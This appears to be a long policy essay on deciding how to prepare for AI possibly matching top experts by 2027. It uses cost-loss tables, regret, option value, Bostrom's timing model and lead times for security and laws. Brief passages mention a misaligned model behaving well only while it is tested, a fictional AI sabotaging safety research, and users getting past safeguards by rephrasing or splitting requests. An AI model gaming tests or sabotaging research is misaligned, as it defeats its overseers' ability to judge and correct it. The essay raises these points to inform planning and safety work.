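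People who agree about p can still reach different decisions because they bear different shares of the loss. Bengio and colleagues call this a market failure because many of the harms from AI fall on third parties, while the developer pays for precautions. Suppose a measure costs 2 units and would prevent 57 units of harm. It is worth taking for society as a whole if p is above 3.5%, but a developer that bears only a tenth of the harm would need p above 35%. If a government and a purely self-interested company both put p at 20%, the government would want the measure and the company would not. This is a good reason for governments to require some precautions instead of waiting for companies to choose them.

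The rule is less helpful when the possible loss is human extinction. L is then so large that almost any measure passes, however unlikely it is to be needed or to work. Planners can't take every measure, so they have to rank measures by how much expected loss each prevents for its cost. Planners also have to check whether a measure could make the catastrophe more likely, because even a small chance of that could outweigh its benefits.

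The rule also compares acting now with never acting. A planner who could act later has to consider *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

### Adding a middle option

Most planners have options between ignoring a possible 2027 arrival and committing everything to it. The table below uses the illustrative 20% chance that top-expert AI arrives by the end of 2027, and counts any later arrival as late. The losses are also illustrative, scaled so that 100 is the average damage from an early arrival if the planner has done nothing.

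| Option | Loss if arrival is early | Loss if arrival is late | Expected loss at p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Cheap preparation | 45 | 2 | 10.6 |
| Full commitment | 30 | 20 | 22 |

For a government, cheap preparation might mean drafting emergency powers, deciding who would use them and running an exercise. Full commitment might mean moving most of its technology budget and staff to the problem at once. Each loss in the table includes the cost of the measure and the damage that remains. If AI arrives early, preparation costs 2 and leaves damage of 43, while full commitment costs 20 and leaves damage of 10.

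The expected loss from preparation is 0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 2, or 10.6, about half that of either alternative. Full commitment prevents 90% of the damage from an early arrival, but it still does slightly worse than doing nothing because it has an 80% chance of incurring a large loss for no benefit.

The cost-loss rule also shows that preparation is the best option when p is between about 3.5% and 54.5%. Preparation costs 2 units and prevents 57 units of damage, so it beats doing nothing when p is above 2 ÷ 57, or about 3.5%. Going from preparation to full commitment costs another 18 units and prevents another 33 units of damage, so it is worthwhile only when p is above 18 ÷ 33, or about 54.5%.

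A planner with these losses could therefore raise their probability estimate from 5% to 50% without changing the decision. Forecasts still matter near the probabilities where the decision changes. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% range for top-expert AI before 2028 includes the 54.5% boundary, so someone who trusted the top of that range would choose full commitment.

### Choosing without probabilities

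Planners who don't trust any probability for 2027 enough to use it can compare *regrets* instead. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option for what actually happened. If arrival is early, full commitment has the lowest loss, 30, while doing nothing has a loss of 100 and so a regret of 70. If arrival is late, doing nothing is the best option, and full commitment has a regret of 20.

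| Option | Regret if arrival is early | Regret if arrival is late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Cheap preparation | 15 | 2 | 15 |
| Full commitment | 0 | 20 | 20 |

*Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that option is preparation, the same choice as before. The calculation uses no probabilities, so it is a useful check for a committee whose members will never agree on a forecast.

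But minimax regret ignores probabilities, so it would still favour preparation if the chance of early arrival were one in a million, when the 2 units would almost certainly be wasted. Its result can also change when somebody adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose an adviser proposes a crash programme that costs 23 and leaves damage of only 1 if arrival is early. Its expected loss at 20% is 23.2, the worst of the four options. However, it lowers the best achievable loss in an early arrival from 30 to 24, which raises the largest regret of preparation from 15 to 21. The largest regret of full commitment stays at 20, and that of the crash programme is 23. Minimax regret now favours full commitment, although neither full commitment nor preparation has changed.

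Minimizing expected loss is the better main rule for a planner who has even a rough probability. If minimax regret gives a different answer, the planner should check whether the decision depends on a number they have little reason to trust.

### When preparation is weak or expensive

The two rules led to the same choice because the table included a measure that was useful and needed few resources. The next table changes only that measure, keeping the 20% chance of early arrival and the other two options the same.

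| Preparation available | Loss if early / late | Lowest expected loss | Smallest largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and useful | 45 / 2 | Preparation | Preparation |
| Cheap, but prevents little | 90 / 2 | Preparation, by 0.4 | Full commitment |
| Useful, but costs 12 | 55 / 12 | Do nothing | Full commitment |
| None | none | Do nothing | Full commitment |

If the only choices are doing nothing and committing fully, a planner minimising expected loss would commit only if the chance of a 2027 arrival were above about 22%. A planner whose estimate rose from 20% to 25% would switch from ignoring early arrival to staking almost everything on it. Even good forecasters can't estimate the chance that precisely, so developing a cheap middle option that works can improve the decision more than refining the forecast.

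In 2025, several AI developers took a partial measure when they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards, which made the dangerous uses harder but still let most people use the models. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, disclosure and incident reporting. These measures cost much less than halting development, and they can be useful whether advanced AI arrives early or late.

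It is much less certain whether such measures belong in the first or second row of the table. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, setting out how they will manage risks from more capable models. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well such practices work in the real world. They also note that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A framework that changes nothing the company does would have an r close to zero and would not be worth having, however low its price. Planners should put some effort into checking that a cheap measure works before relying on it.

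### When delay itself costs lives

The table gives full commitment a cost of 20 if AI arrives late, which could be far too low if the commitment includes delaying AI itself. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to estimate the harm from such a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. Bostrom, a philosopher long known for warning about the dangers of superintelligence, compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

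The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have 40 years left to live on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. The model counts only people who are alive today. Launching then raises their life expectancy if

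(1 − risk of failure) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Much of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would be 33%.

In Bostrom's next, more realistic version, the planner can also wait for safety research to make the launch less dangerous. It assumes that research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying at a constant rate. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%.

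Rearranging the formula gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + s)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and s is the rate at which research reduces the risk (0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year). On these assumptions, the best policy is to launch at about a 19% risk of killing everyone, whatever the risk was at the start. At that level, another year of research would save slightly fewer people on average than would die during the wait.

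The best wait depends heavily on what people value. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. It grows to 2.6 years if people care 3% less about each further year into the future. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it is best not to wait. With a typical reluctance to gamble with one's life added, the best wait is 1.1 years.

The death rate in the model is also too high for the next few years. A constant 2.5% a year gives an average of 40 remaining years of life, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so fewer would die during a short delay than the model assumes. Using 0.8% in the formula lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to about 6% and, starting from a risk of 20%, lengthens the best wait from eight months to roughly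 ten years. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, but not by enough over ten years to bring the best wait back to eight months.

### Whose lives count

Counting only people who already exist is a *person-affecting* view. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in a discussion there of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that this assumption settles the answer in advance. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct by now. He added that people alive today do care about humanity's future.

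Bostrom replied that he thought the view was worth working out separately because it might be part of a more plausible one. He was not presenting it as correct, or as the view he would hold after considering everything. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive now is happy.

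Habryka is right about that, and even a moderate concern for future people changes the result. People would die during a delay, but extinction would also prevent later generations from being born. If all future generations together counted for as much as the people alive today, the acceptable risk in Bostrom's original calculation would fall from 19% to about 10%. Giving them more weight would lower it further.

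Delay has risks for future generations too. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that superintelligence could reduce most other threats to humanity's survival, such as synthetic biology, so postponing it leaves people exposed to them for longer. On this argument, delay tends to reduce the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all the other dangers combined, and tends to increase it otherwise.

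In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom asks who has the right to take such a gamble. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but not of everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Even a correct calculation of average life expectancy can't replace that consent.

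### What this means for a 2027 plan

Bostrom doesn't draw a policy from the model alone, partly because real pauses can go wrong in many ways. People may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one they need. Development may move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, and a temporary ban may become permanent. A government considering a pause in 2027 should count these risks among the pause's downsides.

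They are much weaker objections to preparations such as protecting models from theft, drafting emergency powers and building better tests, which need not delay a cure at all. The case for these measures doesn't depend on whether one accepts 40 years, 1,400 years or the person-affecting view.

Bostrom's preferred strategy requires some of this work. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the first superintelligent system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its help. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or a few years before using the system widely. But that works only if the developer can keep the system secure while studying it, and if the system doesn't sabotage the research as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. Before the system existed, a company planning such a pause would need to have its security and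 tests ready and to have decided who could order the pause.

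## Deciding whether to wait for more evidence

Most planners can delay a decision until they know more, but the cost-loss rule leaves out this option. Waiting can save them from paying for a measure they don't need, but it can also leave them without the measure when they need it. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, mostly for decisions about land and factories. They have recently applied the same reasoning to AI and reached conflicting conclusions.

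### Option value

The idea goes back to two papers from 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Both deal with irreversible choices, such as developing a wilderness while people are still learning what it is worth.

Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam. The dam would earn 10 units in its first decade. After that, it would earn another 40, or lose 40 if the valley turns out to have held something more valuable, such as a medicinal plant. The two outcomes are equally likely, so they average zero. An official who relies on that average sees a gain of 10 from building now and nothing from waiting, and so builds.

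But a government that waits a decade can find out which outcome is true and build only if it is the good one. That is worth ½ × 40, or 20, so waiting is better even though it gives up the first decade's earnings. The official undervalued waiting by 20, and this difference is the option value:

**option value = average of the best choices made after learning − best average available without learning**

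Option value can't be negative, because a planner can ignore what they learn, but it can be too small to justify a delay. If the dam earned 25 in its first decade, the government should build at once, even though it could never get the valley back. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) make this point in *Quasi-Option Value*, replying to a critic who had confused the value of the option with the total case for preservation.

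Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for business investment. A firm that can build a factory but doesn't know whether the price of its product will rise or fall holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option. Neither the firm's option value nor the valley's depends on disliking risk, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) showed that the two have the same formula.

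### Three conditions for waiting

Waiting makes sense only if useful information will arrive in time and the choice will still be open. Fisher points out that the right to postpone a decision has no value if you won't learn anything, and neither does information you can no longer use.

A minister has little reason to wait for forecasters to agree on the year AI will match top experts. They probably won't agree soon, since they have disagreed for years while sharing most of their evidence. There is a better reason to wait for evidence on whether other companies are speeding up as much as Anthropic, because outside evaluators could find out within months.

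Whether information comes in time depends on how long the measure takes to put in place. Six months' warning is enough for a measure that takes three months, but not for one that takes eighteen.

The option to act can also disappear while the planner waits. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* distinguishes a gradual loss of benefits from the closing of a window of opportunity, after which nothing like the original action is possible. A parliament willing to pass an AI law this year may have lost interest by next year. If a developer delays hiring security engineers, its competitors may hire them first.

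### A wait-or-act calculation

Suppose a measure costs 10 units and saves 60 if top-expert AI arrives by the end of 2027, but saves nothing if it arrives later. Using the illustrative 20% chance of early arrival from the planning distribution, acting now has an expected value of 0.2 × 60 − 10 = 2 units.

A planner who could wait for perfect information would pay for the measure only if arrival was going to be early. Waiting would then be worth 0.2 × (60 − 10), or 10. If *q* is the chance that the information comes too late to use, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *q*). Acting now is worth 0.2 × 60 − 10, or 2, so waiting is better if *q* is below 80%.

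The planner might also spend 2 units on preparation that removes the delay, such as drafting the rules, agreeing a contract with a supplier and training the people who would carry out the measure. They could then wait for the information and still act in time. This is worth 10 − 2 = 8, whatever q is.

| Chance that information comes too late | Act now | Wait | Prepare, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
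| 0% | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 8 |

In this example, preparing is always better than acting now, and it is better than waiting once q is above 20%. It is also a good choice for people with very different forecasts. If p is the chance of early arrival, preparing is worth 50p − 2 and acting now is worth 60p − 10, so acting now is better only if p is above 80%.

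Real preparation rarely removes all of the delay, but it still beats acting now if the remaining chance of being too late is below 60%. A more important assumption is that the measure is useless if AI arrives late, but good computer security, for example, protects a company from thieves in any year. If the measure also brought 8 units of benefit after a late arrival, acting now would be worth 8.4, slightly more than preparing. Planners should therefore look for measures they would want anyway and stop postponing them.

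### Will the evidence come early enough?

Ord argues that the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved before the events happen. If he is right, q is close to 100% for anyone who insists on certainty.

The record of past forecasts supports him. Forethought reproduces a graph of forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, where the average time until human-level AI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Surveys of thousands of AI researchers found that their expected dates moved about 30% closer between 2022 and 2023. Even after learning so much, people were far from agreement, and the 80% intervals in those surveys ran from years to centuries.

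The arrival of human-level AI may not be obvious when it happens. Ord compares human-level AI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can agree that they are below the cloud or above it, but the mist thickens so gradually that they can't agree on when they entered it. A government that waits for everyone to agree that AI has reached human level could still be waiting after it has.

But few decisions need certainty. The measure in the example is worth taking if the chance of early arrival is above one in six, so evidence is useful if it can move the planner's estimate across that threshold. Suppose a warning sign would appear before 75% of early arrivals, but also in 20% of the cases where AI arrives late. Seeing the sign would raise the chance of early arrival from 20% to 48%, and not seeing it would lower the chance to 7%. Acting only when the sign appears is worth 5.9 units if it comes in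 time, which is less than the 10 from perfect information but almost three times the value of acting now. If there is a chance q that the sign comes too late to use, waiting for it is worth 5.9 × (1 − q), which is better than acting now unless q is above about 66%.

Signs of this kind have already appeared. METR published its measurement of faster progress at Anthropic in early November 2026. If the AI Futures Project's 2027 dates for a superhuman AI researcher are right, planners got between three months and a little over a year of warning. That is enough time to test an emergency plan or restrict access to a model, but too little to pass most new laws. Planners got this warning only because Anthropic let METR, an outside evaluator, see its internal data.

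Evidence can also point one way and then the other. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says he recorded a video about why many experts had moved their expected dates later, but opinion was already shifting back by the time he published it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. A planner who cancelled and restarted a large programme with each such change would pay for both the cancellation and the restart.

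Ord is therefore right that nobody should wait for the arrival date to become clear. His argument is weaker against waiting a few months for a particular piece of evidence, provided the planner has already done the slow parts of the work.

### Learning from time and learning from use

The evidence discussed so far arrives whether or not the planner acts, which Fisher and Hanemann call *independent learning*. Some facts about AI come to light only when people use it, which they call *dependent learning*. Biologists can study a valley's medicinal plants without anyone building a dam, so that learning is independent. Learning whether there is oil off the California coast is dependent, because a company can find out only by drilling, which means starting to develop the site. If information comes only from development, the case for some development becomes stronger.

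This distinction is behind the main disagreement in the economics of AI adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume independent learning. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and the better it is, the more damage these do. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched can't go back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if they prove to harm learning.

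A sector should switch when

**extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck**

Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so the case for waiting usually weakens and more sectors should switch to the new technology. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. Firms that bear only part of the damage switch too early, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

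Their most surprising result is that faster improvement can justify slower adoption. They discount the future at 4% a year. If the technology improves by 2.6% a year, a loss that begins at 1 unit a year and grows at the same rate has a present value of 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 units. If the rate is 3.8%, the present value is 500 units. The benefits grow too, but a short delay gives up only a small part of them.

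Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive and would leave half of the sectors that had switched stuck. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years with the slower-growing technology and almost 60 with the faster one. But putting their numbers into their formula shows that the faster technology should get its first users sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, because it becomes worth using earlier.

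These figures depend on assumptions that don't suit a 2027 arrival. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting loses nothing at first. Learning is also very slow, since a year without a disaster lowers the chance of one only from 20% to 19.2%. If AI raised economic growth from 2% to 4%, growth would equal the model's discount rate, at which point the recommended adoption falls to zero. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret the conclusions with caution. They also find that faster improvement should speed up adoption where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

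Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people learn about AI's harms by using it. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible uses that people have adopted, so they learn nothing if they adopt none. If people can stop using AI, a planner may accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether to continue.

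Suppose, for example, that there are two equally weighted periods, and that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 unit in each but also causes 4 units of damage in each if AI is harmful. Without learning, the planner should use AI if the chance of harm is below 25%. If use reveals the harm and the planner can then stop, the limit rises to 40%, where the expected loss of 0.6 in the first period equals the expected gain in the second.

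The table gives the best level of use in the first period for two planners, one just below and one just above the original 25% limit. The laboratory test in the last two rows is certain to find any harm by the end of the period, without anyone having to use the AI.

| Source of learning | Can people stop using AI? | Best use if harm is 20% likely | Best use if harm is 26% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
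| None | Yes or no | Full | None |
| Use | Yes | Full | Full |
| Use | No | About 67% | About 47% |
| Laboratory test | Yes | Full | None |
| Laboratory test | No | None | None |

The last row is closest to the situation Acemoglu and Lensman describe, and the second row gives the strongest argument for fast adoption. If learning about AI requires using it and that use is irreversible, the more optimistic planner becomes more careful and the pessimistic one becomes bolder. Both should start by adopting AI in only part of the economy.

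Gans doesn't think either kind of learning is always better. Laboratory tests work well for medicines and building materials, which behave in much the same way after approval. They work less well if the harm depends on how millions of people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but still change how people behave over several years. Students may lose motivation when AI can do their assignments, but they may also gain a personal tutor.

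### How much use is enough?

Fisher and Hanemann noticed that even when learning depends on development, how much development to allow is still an open question. If one exploratory well is enough to find the oil, nobody has to drill the whole coast.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models the chance that a limited test of an AI release produces information as (users in the test ÷ users needed for certainty)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. With 1% of the users needed for certainty, the test has a 10% chance of being informative if α is 0.5, and a 63% chance if α is 0.1. A few experts can find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, but a small group can't show how it would affect employment.

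Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator first choose between an immediate release and a limited test. If it tests, it should use the results to decide whether to allow a wide release or withdraw the product. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers may be more optimistic than the regulator, and the regulator can't set the right tax without knowing what developers believe. More than 50 financial regulators already let firms try new products on a limited number of customers. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model meant to reveal risks before wider use.

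This approach works well for an AI tutor, customer service agent or medical assistant that the developer runs on its own servers, because the developer can limit the number of users and withdraw the product. Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning is a better guide for publishing the weights of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, since testers can look for that ability before release and nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

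Neither approach works well for a company that wants its most capable model to run its AI research. Using the model would teach the company a lot, as Gans assumes, but it might also lead to a loss of control that nobody could reverse. A misaligned model that can tell a test from real use might behave well throughout the test, so a trial without incidents would be only weak evidence of safety, although all these analyses treat the absence of bad news as reassuring. The company should begin with narrow tasks and tight restrictions, and shouldn't expand the model's role just because nothing has gone wrong.

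### Sorting decisions by reversibility

Planners can avoid a lot of argument by asking how a decision could be undone before asking how likely it is to be right. Decisions are often partly reversible.

| Decision | How to undo it | What remains afterwards | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial evaluation of a model | Stop the trial | The cost of staff and computing | Now, because it produces the evidence |
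| Limited release on the developer's servers | Withdraw access | Harm already done, and users who relied on it | After basic tests, starting with few users |
| Hiring plan | End the contracts | Severance costs and damaged trust | Now for roles that take long to fill |
| Statute | Pass another law | Investments and agencies built around it | Draft now, and set a date for renewal |
| Open-weight release | Impossible | Every copy that anyone has made | After tests for serious misuse |

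Waiting for more evidence before running a trial evaluation usually makes no sense, because the trial is how the planner gets the evidence. The trial should be small enough that an inconclusive result does little harm.

Hiring is easier to reverse for the employer than for the people hired. A government office that takes on 50 specialists and dismisses them a year later may get fewer good applicants the next time it hires. It could start with the few people needed to design the programme and use fixed-term contracts for the rest. Not hiring can also be hard to reverse if training new staff takes a year.

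A parliament can repeal a law in one vote, but by then companies may have spent money complying with it and will want their competitors to have to do the same. An expiry date makes the law easier to drop, but it also gives opponents a fixed date on which to end a law that works. Broad duties, such as reporting serious incidents, need an expiry date less than detailed technical limits do, because they are less likely to become outdated.

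A developer considering an open-weight release can offer the model through its own servers first and publish the weights later. Outside researchers then wait some months longer for full access, but the developer can learn from actual use while it can still withdraw the model.

The same test applies to doing nothing. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a precautionary principle of paying to keep things as they are while new information comes in. Leaving a valley undeveloped keeps it as it is, but if a government postpones AI rules, companies can train and release stronger models in the meantime. Postponing keeps the government's options open only if it could still impose the rules later and they would still work.

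Some protections have to exist before the problem does. Gans suggests a digital library of historical records with time stamps that nobody can alter, so that people could spot a later forgery by its lack of an early stamp. If the library opened only after convincing forgeries had become common, its stamps couldn't show which of the older records were genuine.

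## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Planners also have to decide how much time and money to spend preparing for early and late arrival. Some measures can no longer be ready for a 2027 arrival, so they can only help if AI arrives later. For other measures, planners have to consider how likely each arrival date is and how much good their work would do if AI arrived then.

### The lead-time test

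Subtracting a measure's lead time from the arrival date gives the last day on which work on it can usefully begin:

**latest starting date = arrival date − lead time**

A measure that takes nine months has to begin by the end of March 2027 to be ready for an arrival at the end of that year. The table applies the test to six measures, as of early December 2026. The lead times for the drill and the evaluators are illustrative.

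| Measure | Lead time | Latest start for an arrival at the end of 2027 | Ready if it starts now | Can it help in 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident drill | 2 months | End of October 2027 | February 2027 | Yes |
| Hiring and training evaluators | 9 months | End of March 2027 | September 2027 | Yes, late in the year |
| Security against the most capable states | 2–3 years | End of 2024 to end of 2025 | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Only its quicker parts |
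| A law with a delayed start | 18 months after it passes | Mid-2026 | June 2028 | Only its emergency powers |
| Master's degree | 2 years | End of 2025 | End of 2028 | No |
| New research field | About 10 years | End of 2017 | About 2036 | Hardly |

If the milestone comes in mid-2027, every latest starting date moves six months earlier. A developer could then put off the drill until the end of April, but it would have missed the end of September 2026, the latest date to start training evaluators.

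Contracting outside help can be quicker than hiring staff. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors still need time to learn a company's systems, so a contract signed in December may not produce a useful audit before spring.

Security against the most capable states, known as Security Level 5 (SL5), takes much longer to achieve. AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, thinks reaching it in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. The think tank IFP proposed a national effort lasting two to three years. In *Security*, Thiergart (May 2025) described a task force of about 40 people that wanted American companies to have the option of SL5 within three years.

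The task force's first standard, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), has a target of 2028 or 2029 and splits the lead time in two. Companies would do the slow work early, such as building suitable sites and buying hardware, and could then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. If advanced AI arrives at the end of 2030, a company could decide to switch as late as mid-2030, but it would have to start the slow work by mid-2027 if that work takes three years. In the meantime, it can cut the number of employees able to copy a model's weights.

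Laws can also have fast and slow parts. The SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress have published as a discussion draft, would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt dangerous work almost immediately. Most of its other measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim calls a "very, very long wait". The draft also has to pass, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

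Existing laws are therefore more useful for 2027. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general announced its enforcement unit only about six weeks before that date, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A state that wants its law to work in 2027 should put its effort into staffing the unit that will enforce it.

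The ten-year figure for a research field roughly matches how long AI governance took to grow. Nesov objects in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that a research programme can be useful before it is finished, because researchers could hand even a very incomplete one to the first capable AI researchers. This is a fair point about written research questions, which an AI could take up at once, but it doesn't apply to someone halfway through a degree or to a field that mainly produces people whom governments trust.

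### Why probability is not enough

The test removes some options but doesn't settle how to divide effort among the rest. An obvious approach is to split it in proportion to the probabilities. A funder who sees a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 would spend 20% of the budget on that case and 80% on later ones.

This ignores the people who will join later. Suppose the field has 100 units of effort today and will gain another 200 after 2027 if AI hasn't arrived by then. Also assume that doubling the effort on either case always adds the same amount to the chance of success, so each extra unit does less good than the one before. The best division of all 300 units matches the probabilities, with 60 for early arrival and 240 for late. But the 200 future units can only go to late arrival, so 60 of today's 100 should go to early arrival, although it is only 20% likely.

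Effort aimed at late arrival can also grow. If each unit of effort the field spends today on training and recruiting becomes three units later, the best share for early arrival falls from 60% to about 33%. These figures are illustrative, but both shares are well above 20%.

As a general rule, a planner should shift effort towards the period where the probability of arrival × *leverage* is highest, and stop when the products are equal. Leverage is how much good the next unit of effort would do if AI arrived in that period.

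### Ord on the timing of labour

In 2014, Toby Ord examined a related question for the Global Priorities Project, namely when people trying to prevent human extinction should do different kinds of work. He identified five effects that bear on this timing.

*Nearsightedness* is a reason to wait. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone might spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and then learn that it addressed the wrong problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

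The other four effects are reasons to start early. *Course setting* means finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction, and correcting it is more valuable the sooner it happens. *Self-improvement* includes education, better management and political influence, which bring benefits for longer if people acquire them early. *Growth* means using effort now to have more of it later. Money invested at a few percent a year might buy twice as much work after two or three decades, and Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred extra hours.

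*Serial depth* matters when work has to happen in stages, like building a skyscraper one storey at a time, so extra workers can't fully make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this effect because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

He concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most of the specific research for later. Some early research was still worthwhile because it could show whether a risk was real and make the subject respectable enough to attract others. This was reasonable advice when a survey of experts gave 2040 as the median date for human-level AI.

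A possible 2027 arrival changes how much each effect matters. Planners can already see which companies, models and safeguards an arrival that soon would involve, so nearsightedness is a weak reason to wait. Recruiting that takes five years to produce results would come too late to help. For an arrival in 2040, Ord's original advice still largely applies.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, showed that uncertainty about the date could favour more direct work even in 2015. He compared AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with AI arriving 20 to 70 years later, and multiplied three ratios:

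**value of work on "soon" ÷ value of work on "later" = relative probability × relative usefulness of today's work × relative neglect**

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive "soon" as later, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that the late-arrival problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates direct work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as direct work on late arrival, even though early arrival was less likely.

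A second version assumed that all work attracts more work, so a boost today keeps growing until AI arrives. How neglected each case is then depends on how much work it has already received, and the researchers thought the later case had received three times as much as the early one. The ratio of early to late value becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the later case is about one and a half times as valuable.

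Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two. The estimates also varied a lot. One researcher thought the later problem would receive only 1.4 times as much work, which would lower the first version's result from 3.3 to 0.46. Cotton-Barratt's "soon" ran until 2035, so it would include most of the dates people now call early and many they call late. His method is still useful, but planners need new numbers.

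### The case for concentrating on early arrival

Ryan Greenblatt gives three reasons for focusing on early arrival. It is neglected, since few people are preparing for advanced AI in the next two years, while many more will be working on the problem if it takes ten. It is easier to target, since anyone preparing for 2027 knows roughly which companies, techniques and politicians will matter. It is also riskier, since the world would have less time to prepare, so there is more danger to remove.

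He adds that work for early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. A method for monitoring today's models may well help with later ones, but a plan for the AI industry of 2040 offers little help in 2027. Delaney similarly argues in *What timelines to act on* that someone who prepares for early arrival has time to change plans if AI comes late, whereas someone who prepares for late arrival may not have time if it comes early.

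The argument from risk holds only up to a point, because extra effort may do little where disaster is almost certain. In the S-shaped curve often used to model this, the effect of a small amount of extra effort is proportional to the chance of disaster times the chance of avoiding it. That product is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0475 when disaster is 95% likely, so the same effort does about five times as much good at even odds. Delaney notes that very pessimistic people may therefore have more reason to work on late arrival, where there is still a good chance of success. People who think the overall danger is low should expect most of it to come from unusually early arrival, so they have more reason to work on that.

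Acting on a belief in early arrival can also do damage if the belief is wrong. A company that thinks powerful AI is imminent may race to build it first, hoping to be more careful than its rivals. If powerful AI was decades away, the company has mainly made the danger arrive sooner.

### Forethought's comparison

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough Forethought research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill from January 2026, questions whether early arrival offers more leverage. It compares three dates for the full automation of AI research and development.

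| Automated by the end of | Who leads | What the world is like |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Very likely one of today's leading American companies | Much like today, with limited use of AI outside software and no binding international agreements; AI then improves very fast |
| 2035 | Probably the United States, with a substantial chance of China | People have lived with AI at today's level or above for a decade; AI then improves more slowly |
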